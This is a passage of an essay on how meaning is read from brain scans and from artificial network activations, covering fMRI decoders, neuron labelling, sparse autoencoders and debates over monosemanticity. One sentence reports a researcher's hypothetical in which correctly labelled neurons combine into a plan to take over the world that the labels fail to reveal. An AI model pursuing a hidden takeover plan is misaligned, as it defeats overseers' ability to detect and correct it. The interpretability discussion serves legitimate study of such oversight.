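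That score makes the decoder sound more precise than it was. The decoder tended to find the right region of the embedding space but not the right word. When Pereira and colleagues ranked all 180 words by closeness to each prediction, the right word scored 0.74 on average, where 0 is last place and 1 is first. That is about 48th place, compared with about 90th by guessing.

They also tried the decoder on scans of people reading sentences. Eight people read 384 sentences and six people read another 243, which the project's funding agency had prepared. For every participant, the decoder beat chance at telling a sentence about an accordion from one about a butterfly, from one about a clarinet, and even from another sentence about an accordion. These people saw only text, so the decoder can't have relied entirely on the pictures used in training.

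But each sentence's embedding was the average of its content words' embeddings. "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse" have the same average, so this method could not have matched each scan to the right sentence, even if the two scans were very different. David Chalmers wanted his thought log to contain whole propositions to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues reconstructed continuous language from fMRI scans with the help of a language model. *Decoding Mandarin Action Verbs from EEG Using a Dual-LSTM Network* describes advanced computational models as essential for this kind of work, because the signals are noisy and language is highly structured. The language model supplies fluency that may not come from the scan, so a well-formed sentence is not evidence that the person was thinking in well-formed sentences. Researchers have to check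 the output against what the person heard.

A decoder's wrong guesses can also be informative. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, a decoder predicted words from recordings of the magnetic fields around people's heads. When people read or heard "night", its top five predictions were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". "Evening" is close to "night" in meaning, but "bed" is presumably there because people write about beds and nights together. Charles Osgood's complaint about word associations also applies here. The decoder's mistakes reflect which words are close together in the embedding space, and not necessarily which ideas are close together in the person's mind.

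These results don't refute the no-extraction claim, because someone who had only the scans, without knowing which word went with which scan, would have had nothing to fit the weights to. The labelled scans have the same role as the Cretan place names in the decipherment of Linear B. But the results count against the view that brain activity reveals nothing about content even with the help of labels.

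### Pictures, captions and imagined scenes

A decoder trained on the brain activity of people reading might pick up something about reading rather than meaning. One way to check is to train it on words and test it on pictures. In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) showed each of six people more than 8,000 photographs and captions over 10 or 11 sessions, for 3.5 seconds per item. The photographs and captions appeared separately, and the test items were 70 photographs and their 70 captions.

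On pairwise tests, where chance is 50%, decoders trained only on captions were right about pictures 73% of the time, and decoders trained only on pictures were right about captions 68% of the time. The caption-trained decoders averaged 72.5% over both kinds of test, so they must have scored about 72% on captions, slightly less than on pictures. What they learned was evidently not specific to printed words. Decoders trained on both kinds of scan did best, averaging 82%.

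These decoders also worked to some extent when participants only imagined a scene. The researchers gave each participant three captions to memorise before the first scan, and the participant later imagined each scene for ten seconds at a time. Decoders trained on pictures and captions identified the imagined scene 84% of the time when choosing among those three scenes, and 72% of the time when the 70 test scenes were added as candidates. Nikolaus and colleagues think the drop came mostly from how they standardised the predictions.

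Individual results are more uneven than the averages suggest. When the researchers searched 41,118 candidates for the closest matches, they matched a train to a train, but horses to zebras and a teddy bear to pizza.

Even for scans of people looking at photographs, the decoder could learn to predict an embedding of a human-written caption instead of features of the photograph. Targets from the language model GPT-2, which learned from text alone, gave 85.3% accuracy, and the best targets that combined text and images gave 85.7%. Targets from DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, still gave 82%, so a decoder can work without a text-based embedding. But the researchers still had to know which photograph each person was looking at and which caption went with it.

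The test of whether reading and seeing share a pattern also has a flaw. Participants had to press a button when a caption matched the picture before it, or a picture matched the caption before it. This could have encouraged them to picture a scene while reading, or to describe it to themselves while looking. Nikolaus and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether the shared patterns would be as widespread in people who were just reading or just looking.

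### One person's key and another person's brain

Pereira and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each participant, but researchers have since found ways to use one person's decoder on someone else. If every brain needed its own decoder, a decoder would be little more than a record of which activity went with which stimulus in one person's brain.

In *Through their eyes*, Ferrante, Boccato and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to reconstruct pictures from one person's brain scans, using 8,859 images. They then used 952 other images that four people had all seen to learn how to convert the other three people's activity into the first person's. After the conversion, the first person's decoder worked about as well on the others as decoders trained for a single person usually do. They estimate that this could save 90% of the scanning, which often takes 20 hours per person. However, they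 calculated their scores on the same 952 images they had used to learn the conversion. They argue that this is fair because the decoder was not trained on those images, but the conversion was, so the scores may be too generous. They kept 30 images out of both stages but used them only for comparison by eye.

Tang and Huth (2026), in *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, transferred models that run in the opposite direction. An encoding model starts with the words of a story and predicts how each voxel will respond. The researchers had four participants and treated each in turn as the newcomer, with the other three as references. The method has three steps:

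1. Scan the reference participants while they listen to five hours of stories, and learn how their voxels respond to features of the words. Call these weights β.
2. Have the newcomer listen to a few of the same stories, and learn to predict the newcomer's voxels from the reference participants' voxels. Call these weights γ.
3. Multiply the two to predict the newcomer's response to any word: βγ.

Suppose a reference voxel responds with 2 units for each unit of some feature, such as relatedness to food. If one of the newcomer's voxels is half as active as that voxel during the shared stories, it should respond with 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit for each unit of the feature. In practice, the method predicts the response of each of the newcomer's voxels from up to 10,000 voxels in each reference participant.

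To check the result, Tang and Huth compared it with a model trained on five other hours of scans from the newcomer. For each voxel, they listed the 20 words out of 10,470 that each model predicted would produce the strongest response. The lists could overlap by more than 10%, or just over two words in 20, which is small but more than 50 times the 0.19% expected by chance. A transferred map based on 24 minutes of the newcomer's scans separated regions for social, mental, violent and personal concepts, which a map made from those 24 minutes alone had lumped together.

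Twenty minutes of silent film could replace the stories, so the new participant needed no language during the scan. The resulting map still captured many details of the one based on five hours of speech. Tang and Huth hope this will help map the brains of children and of people who have trouble understanding language. However, the word features still came from text, and the researchers had to know that everybody was watching the same film.

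*Unsupervised method for representation transfer from one brain to another* describes an attempt to match two people's brain responses to words without information about which responses belong together. For several pairs of people, the method came close to the best score possible with that information, but for other pairs it scored near zero. Like the vec2vec experiment, which used embedding models instead of brains, it matches patterns without revealing what they are about.

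### Information that nobody uses

Suppose an animal has three neurons that respond to the number of fish it can see, from 0 to 7, in binary. The first stands for 4, the second for 2 and the third for 1, so for five fish the first and third neurons fire. If a, b and c are 1 for a neuron that fires and 0 for one that doesn't, a researcher can recover the number with a weighted sum:

4a + 2b + c = 4 + 0 + 1 = 5

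This decoder would be right every time. But suppose only the third neuron connects to the rest of the brain. The animal can then respond only to whether the number of fish is odd or even, so the exact number the researcher decoded makes no difference to what the animal does.

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. The dictum holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that decodability is a poor guide to what a brain represents, although they also suggest ways to improve on it. Pereira and colleagues' method illustrates the problem, because they chose their 5,000 voxels for how well those voxels predicted embeddings, which measures how useful the voxels are to the decoder and not to the person.

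A decoder can also identify the correct number without using the same features as the brain. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports successful decoding of binary representations of numbers from their decimal features. This was possible because the two number systems map onto each other systematically. A researcher who assumed that the brain used the same features as the decoder would have wrongly concluded that it represented numbers in decimal form.

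The neuroscientist Romain Brette traces such mistakes to the questions that researchers ask. For decades they have debated whether neurons carry information in how often they fire or in exactly when. In *Philosophy of the Spike*, Brette (2015) objects that researchers in this debate take the point of view of an outside observer, who checks whether the rate or timing of firing varies with the stimulus. He thinks the relevant question is which of the two has a causal role in neural activity. He later extended his criticism to the coding metaphor in general, arguing that a code carries information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. An experimenter knows that the picture was of a fish, but the neurons receive only signals from other neurons.

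One answer is to include causation in the definition of a code. *Time Is of the Essence* counts a difference in neural activity as part of a code only if it affects how the rest of the nervous system works. In the fish example, the code would then include only odd and even. This avoids Brette's objection, but it means that finding correlations with a decoder is no longer enough to show that there is a code.

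Decoders that transfer between people suggest another reply. If a decoder trained on one person's brain activity helps to decode another's, the patterns it relies on can't be peculiar to the first person. Brains must share enough organisation for the same kinds of content to go with corresponding patterns, and it would be strange if they shared that much organisation and didn't use it.

This is a reasonable argument against the idea that decoders find only flukes, but it doesn't fully answer Ritchie and colleagues. Most people blush when they are embarrassed, so someone who learned to detect embarrassment from one person's cheeks could probably detect it from another's, but that doesn't show that anyone uses their own cheeks to work out that they are embarrassed. A shared brain pattern could likewise be a side effect of the processing that matters.

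Evidence from brain damage is better on this point. Nikolaus and colleagues cite patients who, after damage to particular regions, had trouble retrieving or using knowledge whether it came from words or from pictures. That suggests the brain was using something in those regions. But the regions where decoding works best can differ from the regions that matter. One theory holds that the anterior temporal lobes, near the front of the brain's sides, are the main hub for meaning, yet Nikolaus and colleagues did not find the strongest shared patterns there. This may count against the theory, or it may just be because ordinary fMRI gets a weak signal from those lobes.

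### The robot and its map

If scientists need a key to read a brain, does the brain need one too? Worden (2025), in *Computers, meaning, and consciousness*, thinks so, and concludes that a brain that was only a computer could not be conscious of anything outside it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Consciousness arises from physical events in the brain.
2. It contains information about the outside world that is not in code.
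3. All the information in a brain, if the brain is only a computer, is in code, as patterns of firing.
4. To turn coded information into consciousness, something must decode it.
5. The information needed for decoding is not in the brain.
6. There is no other good place for it to come from.

Worden illustrates the fifth step with a floor-cleaning robot that bumps into obstacles A, B and C and stores a map of them in its memory. Its designer knows which part of the memory stands for A, but nothing inside the computer specifies this. Worden accepts that the robot's wheels decode the map in a sense, since they steer it around A, but he denies that decoding into movement is the kind that conscious experience requires.

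Worden also argues that even the mathematics is up to the interpreter. Take a machine that turns 2 and 3 into 5. If we read each number n as 10ⁿ, the same machine turns 100 and 1,000 into 100,000, so it is multiplying instead of adding. This is like Quine's reinterpretations of "Harry", and it works for a machine in isolation. But if the machine is connected to a coin slot and a sweet dispenser, so that two coins followed by three coins produce five sweets, then multiplying 100 by 1,000 no longer fits the coins. Worden could rightly reply that the coin slot and dispenser are outside the computer. But then he has shown only that meaning depends partly on a system's surroundings, as Putnam and Burge did. He hasn't shown that a working robot with wheels and sensors has no meaning in it.

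His fourth step is harder to accept. A spy needs a key to turn an encrypted message into a language she understands. If a brain had to turn its firing into something else before it could be conscious of a coffee cup, we could ask what understands the result. Worden uses this kind of regress to reject the suggestion that one part of the brain decodes another, but it seems to me just as much a problem for his demand that something has to do the decoding. Defenders of integrated information theory would also reject the fourth step, since they think a system's causal structure is already an experience.

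Worden suggests that the brain might contain an analogue model of the space around us, something like a hologram, in which neighbouring points correspond to neighbouring points in the room. He thinks such a model would need little or no decoding. But its shape alone can't determine which room it represents, just as one street plan could fit several towns. Worden offers the idea only as something to investigate, and he concedes that analogue models may need some decoding. If they do, the problem he raises for computers would also apply to his own proposal.

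Brain decoders give him only limited support. They confirm that scientists get their key from outside the brain they are reading, but they can't show that the person in the scanner needs the same key. Someone can recognise a coffee cup without knowing which of their neurons respond to cups, just as the robot can avoid obstacle A without its designer's notes.

### Predicting what someone is conscious of

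The philosopher Sascha Benjamin Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, discusses tests in which researchers use neural data to predict something about consciousness. One of these, which he calls a What-Test, predicts what a person is conscious of. His example is an experiment by Horikawa and colleagues, who used a classifier trained on fMRI scans to predict what people would say they had dreamed.

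If the classifier predicts a dream about a car but the sleeper reports one about a horse, Fink points out that there are at least three possible explanations. Researchers may be wrong about which neural features make a content conscious, about what gives a brain state its content, or about where in the brain the content is. The test can't distinguish between these errors, so one wrong prediction doesn't refute any particular theory. The sleeper may also be unable to report the dream accurately. People sometimes see shapes as they fall asleep that they could draw but couldn't identify, and someone with a severe language disorder might dream vividly but be unable to report it.

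He also argues that, without further assumptions, nobody can predict from neural data what someone is conscious of. If content depends partly on the outside world, other people can help to check what it is, but no brain state is enough to determine it. If content is narrow, meaning that it depends only on the brain, a brain state could be enough, but there may be no way to check the content from outside. A person, a squid and a robot might all represent danger, even though very different things are going on inside them.

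As evidence, Fink notes that Horikawa and colleagues trained their classifiers separately for each individual. He attributes this to the lack of a theory of neural content detailed enough to make predictions from one person to another. This part of his case is now weaker, because Ferrante and colleagues reconstructed what people were seeing with a decoder trained on someone else, and Tang and Huth improved a new participant's map with only 20 minutes of silent film.

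But neither group predicted content from neural data alone. Both also needed to know which pictures, stories or films the participants had in common, and both had an existing model whose inputs or outputs they could already interpret. They found a practical way to transfer a key without a theory of why it works. Fink's main claim therefore still holds if it is about predicting content from a scan without such help. It shouldn't be read as denying that scans can help predict content, since Fink says that What-Tests could be among the most promising tests, even if they are unlikely to be decisive.

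Fink prefers to test for the character of an experience, or how things seem to the person. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. The illusion is stronger for some people than others, and a researcher could try to predict its strength from a person's brain. Fink calls this a How-Test. The researcher doesn't have to decide what gives the experience its content, but still relies on people to indicate what they see.

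A researcher could also measure the strength of the illusion by asking people to adjust one circle until it seemed the same size as the other, then recording the difference in millimetres. Two people could have equally strong illusions while one was looking at coins and the other at buttons, so even a perfect prediction of that difference would not show what either of them took the circles to be.

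## Where the labels on a neural network's features come from

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial neural network exactly and run the network again on any input they like. But the activations come without labels, just as voxel values in a brain scan do. If a diagram of a network has a part marked "dogs", a person or another model put that label there.

### How a neuron gets a label

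The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts or pictures, and keep those that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show them to a person or a language model, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description and some new inputs to a judge, usually another language model. The judge predicts how active the neuron will be on each input, and the label's score depends on how close the predictions are.

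Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 and 4 on the six words "The dog dropped a red ball", and somebody has labelled it "dogs". A judge who relies on the label predicts 8 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. A common score is the share of the variation that the predictions explain:

1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

The average activation is 2 and the only error is 4, on "ball", so the score is 1 − 16/56 = 0.71. The label "dogs and balls" could raise it to 1, but so could "things you need for a game of fetch". A text about someone throwing a stick would help choose between them. In a network that classifies photographs, no picture would help choose between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", because a judge would predict the same activations from either label.

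The score also depends on the judge. If we replaced "dogs" with the Finnish word "koirat", a judge who knew Finnish would do just as well as before, but one who didn't could only guess, even though the neuron hadn't changed. So the score measures how well a reader who already understands the label can use it to predict activations, not what "dogs" means.

Labels of this kind describe what activates a neuron, which may differ from what the neuron contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated label for what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

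### Cats, cars and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons seemed to have no single label. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* retells the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Two neurons could represent five concepts if each concept had its own pair of activations, such as 0.5 and 0 for "dog" and 1 and 0.5 for "apple". But the combined activations for "dog" and "heart" might then look like those for "apple".

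If networks work like this, asking what one neuron means is like asking whom the digit 7 stands for in a telephone directory. Researchers therefore built sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that look for meaningful combinations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations, h, as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f is the amount of that pattern on a given input. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes close to the original activations, while a penalty keeps most of the amounts at zero.

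Suppose that two neurons have activations (3, 4), and that the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations are exactly equal to 3 of the first direction plus 4 of the second, and also to 5 of the third alone. If the penalty is the total of the amounts, it is 7 using the first two directions and 5 using the third, so the autoencoder is trained to use the third. But researchers chose to favor few features, and the rest of the network may not use the two activations as a single feature.

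The autoencoder works only with numbers, so its features also come without names, and researchers label them by the same three steps. Shi, Li and colleagues warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that a feature people can describe well may not be one the network uses. An autoencoder can also score well while splitting one of the network's features into several.

Some evidence suggests that the features reflect more than the labellers' ideas. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared features with HowNet, a database in which experts have broken concepts down into small units of meaning, much as Katz and Fodor broke "boy" down into young, male and human. A few features matched a whole unit, but more often one unit corresponded to several features from different layers. Some combinations of features also fitted a unit in ways that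 HowNet's experts had not recorded, so those connections can't have come from the experts, although people had to check by hand that they made sense.

### A pointed shape

The cat-and-car neuron got a new label in October 2026. Nick Cammarata, who works at the American startup Goodfire and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the neuron famous, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and most of his field had misread the evidence for superposition. In an account quoted by the blogger thezvi, he describes going back to a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, wondering for a few seconds what one thing they might have in common, and deciding that it was a V shape.

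One neuron responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars seen at an angle, both of which are pointed. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet trains' noses and pool tables' corners also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

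This resembles Panofsky's argument about the painting of Judith. The new label is better because nobody who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have predicted that it responds to pool tables, and anyone with the model can test the label further. But the neuron's activations were the same in 2020. The label changed because an interpreter thought of a category that covered them. HeadTopics reports that this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

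The new label may not be complete either. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If the neuron responds more strongly to a cat's face than to an equally pointed flame, "V shape" leaves something out. The label also doesn't explain the cat legs in the original description, unless the legs happened to form a V.

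Another of his examples depends on knowledge that few people have. In a large language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words. Translating the Bengali also led him back to "pr". Someone who could neither decode Base64 nor get the Bengali translated would have concluded that the neuron had no single meaning.

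Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", because it means that nobody has found a good explanation yet. If he is right, the claim that a neuron has one meaning is also partly about the observer, because it means that somebody has found a description they are willing to count as one thing.

### What counts as one job

The essay became famous for its percentages, which come from different tests.

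| Network | Year | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons for which a short description explained over half of the variation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons in a random sample of 500 that had just one main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles that had one main job | About 90% |

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the count behind the first result, 5,203 neurons out of about 307,000. The sample of 500 is large enough, since chance alone would shift a figure of 70% by only about four percentage points either way. But having "one main meaning" is a different and probably easier test than predicting more than half of a neuron's variation. A neuron could have one clear meaning and still vary in ways that a short description doesn't predict. thezvi, who admires the essay, also points out that the 1.7% and 90%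 figures aren't directly comparable.

The third row is a count of poles, and each neuron has two, one for positive activations and one for negative. If the two poles were independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have a single function at each pole. Even those neurons could have two unrelated functions, one for each sign.

For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about another 7% of poles have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and explains in a long note how much the figures depend on the judge. One neuron fires strongly for the *Titanic* and more weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so whether it has one job depends on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it. The automated tool also assigned this neuron seemingly unrelated jobs, but in those cases the next word was often "boat".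 The tool missed this because it used only the preceding words.

Cammarata also describes a neuron that, during training, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and counts such extensions as related to the neuron's main function. Each step is easy to follow, but a long enough chain of them can connect almost anything. He says he doesn't think a single score is very important and included one because early readers felt lost without it.

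Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that the labels may be incomplete. In an example that Hindustan Times describes, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks, and the labels wouldn't help anyone discover the plan even though both were correct.

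*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* helps to explain why the two sides disagree. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five tests that researchers use for whether a unit has a single meaning:

- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description covers its behaviour.
- It has a single causal role in the network.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

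A unit can pass one test and fail another. The neuron for "John" fails the first test because a password program and a Gospel have little in common, but "adds the word John" briefly describes what it does in both cases.

On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical paper that Cammarata had promised. They used AI agents to describe neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a judge given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Second, the judge could simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word, and replacing a switched-off neuron with this simulation repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable. Third, the descriptions could be used to write new texts that activated the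 neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Random text makes the first test fairly easy. If a neuron fired for Colorado, the label "American states" would probably do almost as well as "Colorado". The third test is more impressive, because a label that merely summarised the strongest examples in the collection would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Their appendix includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role for tornadoes. (Both words end in "ado", which may or may not be the reason.)

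All of this comes from Cammarata's own company. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a programme run by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That only partly supports him, because a neuron could contribute "cat" to one answer and "car" to the next without ever contributing both at once.

In late November the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how many neurons each of 23 models needs, but not what those neurons mean. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token with little loss of accuracy rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, someone would still have to work out what 286,000 labels mean together. inneratom-ai announced a separate study of the 90% claim but had not published it by 28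 November.

### Other data and untrained networks

A label also depends on which inputs the researchers collected. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the apparent meaning of a neuron in the language model BERT could change when they looked at a different dataset. Something similar could happen with the V-shape neuron. Researchers might have labelled it "cat faces" if they had only photographs of pets, or "fronts of cars" if they had only street scenes. Either label could have scored well on more pictures of the same kind.

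Neuroscientists have the same problem. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'*, Binxu Wang warns that calling a brain cell a "cat neuron" can be misleading, because people chose the test images and may have left out whatever the cell responds to most strongly. She and Carlos Ponce instead use a program that generates images and adjusts them according to the cell's responses. The label then depends less on which pictures the researchers chose, but someone still has to look at the generated images and describe what they show.

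A more worrying control uses language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on such models, labelled the features automatically, and got scores similar to those for trained models. One explanation they consider is that the structure is already in the text and a random network largely preserves it. The word "Tuesday" enters a random network as the same list of numbers every time, so some direction may respond reliably to it. The label "the word Tuesday" would then be accurate, even though the network had learned nothing about days of the week.

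Shi and colleagues describe a related experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. The network was trained, but the autoencoders' directions stayed close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

Neither result shows that the labels on trained networks are wrong. A trained network might have a feature for "Tuesday" that it uses to work out that tomorrow is Wednesday. But the label's score could be the same with or without that ability, so a high score isn't evidence for it. To test for the ability, researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the answer changed. A method can pass this kind of control. When Lässig tried to identify digit neurons from their connections, untrained networks gave results close to chance.

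### Readers that answer in words

Two newer methods don't need anyone to look through examples and think of a label. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads out words from a network's inner layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Roughly, the method works like this:

1. At many places in many texts, calculate how a small change in each activation of a layer would affect the scores of words that the network might produce later.
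2. Average these results to get one table for the layer.
3. Multiply a new list of activations by the table. The words with the highest scores are the readout.

For instance, if raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score for "Italy" by 0.3 on average, the entry in the table is 3, and an activation of 2 adds 6 to the score. If the network is computing the capital of the country where pizza comes from, "Italy" might appear in the readout before the network outputs "Rome".

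Researchers don't have to propose the word "Italy" themselves, because the table connects the state to the network's own vocabulary. This improves on labelling by hand, but the network got its vocabulary from human writing, and a reader who knows nothing about Italy learns little from the readout. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also describe an improved version that discards unhelpful groups of activations and filters out spurious words. To judge that a word is spurious, or that the lens has found the right intermediate step, researchers need some idea of what to expect.

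The J-lens finds only states that can affect the words the network produces. Gurnee and colleagues call these states the J-space, which is only part of the network's activity. The readout could miss a state that affects the answer without making any particular word more likely.

Natural language autoencoders can produce whole descriptions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) explains that one part turns activations into text and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the text has preserved.

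A description can be false even when the reconstruction is close. In David Lewis's story, one lantern could have meant either land or sea, as long as the lookout and the rider agreed. The two parts of the autoencoder could similarly use "the text is about apples" for states that occur when the input is in French. The reconstruction could be perfect even though the description would mislead every human reader. Starting with models that already write ordinary English makes this less likely, but researchers still need to compare the descriptions with inputs they understand. They also have to allow for the model's fluency, as with sentences reconstructed from brain scans.

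Whether such a reader has the familiarity that Panofsky, Geertz and Taylor thought necessary depends on whose standard we apply. Suppose a network processes Geertz's story about the boy who parodies a wink. A good describer should produce "a boy is making fun of someone's wink" and not "a boy is closing one eye". Researchers can check this because they have the story. If the describer usually gets such cases right, it seems to meet Panofsky's standard, since he accepted that people could learn about the *Last Supper* from a book. It wouldn't meet Taylor's standard, which requires entering into a way of life.

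A describer trained on a large number of activations, together with the texts that produced them, also has more exposure to the network's states than any human interpreter. But it has to describe those states in English, which may not have words for everything it detects.

### States that nobody can translate

Pierucci and colleagues propose that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. Researchers could find one, record when it is active, change it and observe the effect on the model's behaviour without being able to say what it represents. They could refer to it by an identifier such as "feature 4,127", as scholars can refer to a sign in Linear A that they can't translate.

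Their formal argument is that some properties of an idealised network's internal states have no finite description. There are infinitely many finite descriptions, but they can all be put in one numbered list, and the possible properties can't.

A real network has a finite number of states, but a similar argument works if we want the descriptions to be short. If we treat a property as the set of states that have it, a system with 1,000 possible states has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ properties. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives only about 27¹⁰⁰, or roughly 2⁴⁷⁶, strings of up to 100 characters, so nearly all of the properties have no description that short.

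The same is true of a sock drawer with 1,000 possible arrangements, and nobody thinks it has concepts that humans lack. The important question is whether a trained network uses any of the properties we can't describe. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this is an empirical question, which the counting doesn't settle.

It is also hard to say when a description is adequate. People can understand a concept even if their language has no single word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, where English has only "blue", but an English speaker can say "lighter blue" and learn to draw the line where Russians do. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the feeling of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. English has no single word for this feeling, but most people understand the description at once.

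No combination of words could adequately describe a state that is untranslatable in the stronger sense, even for someone who had spent years studying when it occurs. Researchers would struggle to tell such a state from one that nobody has understood yet. The 2% to 4% of poles that Cammarata can't explain could be either kind. For example, specialists thought for six years that the cat-and-car neuron was an arbitrary mixture, when the word "pointed" described it.

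## Whether a network's use of its states gives them meaning

A label such as "V shape" describes the inputs that activate a neuron. Someone who thinks that meaning is use would instead ask what the rest of the network does with the activation. Researchers can investigate this by changing an activation and running the network again. In the animal that counts fish, they would find that changing two of the three neurons had no effect.

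### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, the researcher needs to know what it would be for a network to represent a word as a verb, and to do so wrongly. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

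- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly on some input.

If a probe can tell nouns from verbs by the activations alone, the activations contain that information. To test whether BERT uses it, researchers can erase it, leave the rest of the activations unchanged, and see whether BERT gets worse at judging grammar. To test for misrepresentation, they can replace the noun pattern with the verb pattern and see whether the later layers treat "waltzes" as a verb.

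The third condition is the most controversial. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with theories on which a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. But smoke can't misrepresent fire. Suppose a state that usually occurs when a camera sees a dog also occurs when it sees a fox at dusk. The state could be misrepresenting the fox as a dog, or correctly representing "dog or fox at dusk". Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation must deal with it. One influential answer is that evolution or a history of successful use has given the state the function of indicating dogs. Harding starts from the network's task, so if the task is to find dogs, the response to the fox is an error.

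*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation shouldn't depend on a task, at least in a general theory. It also drops the third condition, that a state must be able to misrepresent, on the grounds that representing and misrepresenting don't explain anything by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its purposes. Both papers may be right that researchers can recognise a representation without it. But a state that could never be wrong would have the same defect as Fred Dretske's signals.

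### Two agents and seven tokens

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, did not set out to test Harding's conditions, but their experiment provides numbers for all three. Two small networks, or agents, play a cooperative game of ten steps. Each has a private state of 0, 1 or 2, which it sees only at the start. At every step it sends its partner one of six tokens or a seventh that means silence. It also takes one action that depends on its own state and one that depends on its partner's. The right action for the partner's state is the remainder when

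partner's state + own context + step number

is divided by 3. The context is another number that the agent can see for itself. If the partner's state is 2, the context is 4 and the step is 3, the sum is 9 and the right action is 0. The agents start without a code, and the reward doesn't specify which token should stand for which state. Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs separately.

| Harding's condition | What Wu and Xiao did | Result |
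|---|---|---|
| Information | Predicted the partner's state from an agent's memory | 33% correct at the start, 99.9% after two rounds of messages |
| Use | Silenced the messages | Correct actions for the partner's state fell from 91% to 33% |
| Misrepresentation | Gave an agent messages from a member of another pair | No better than silence on average, and worse in 51 of 90 combinations |

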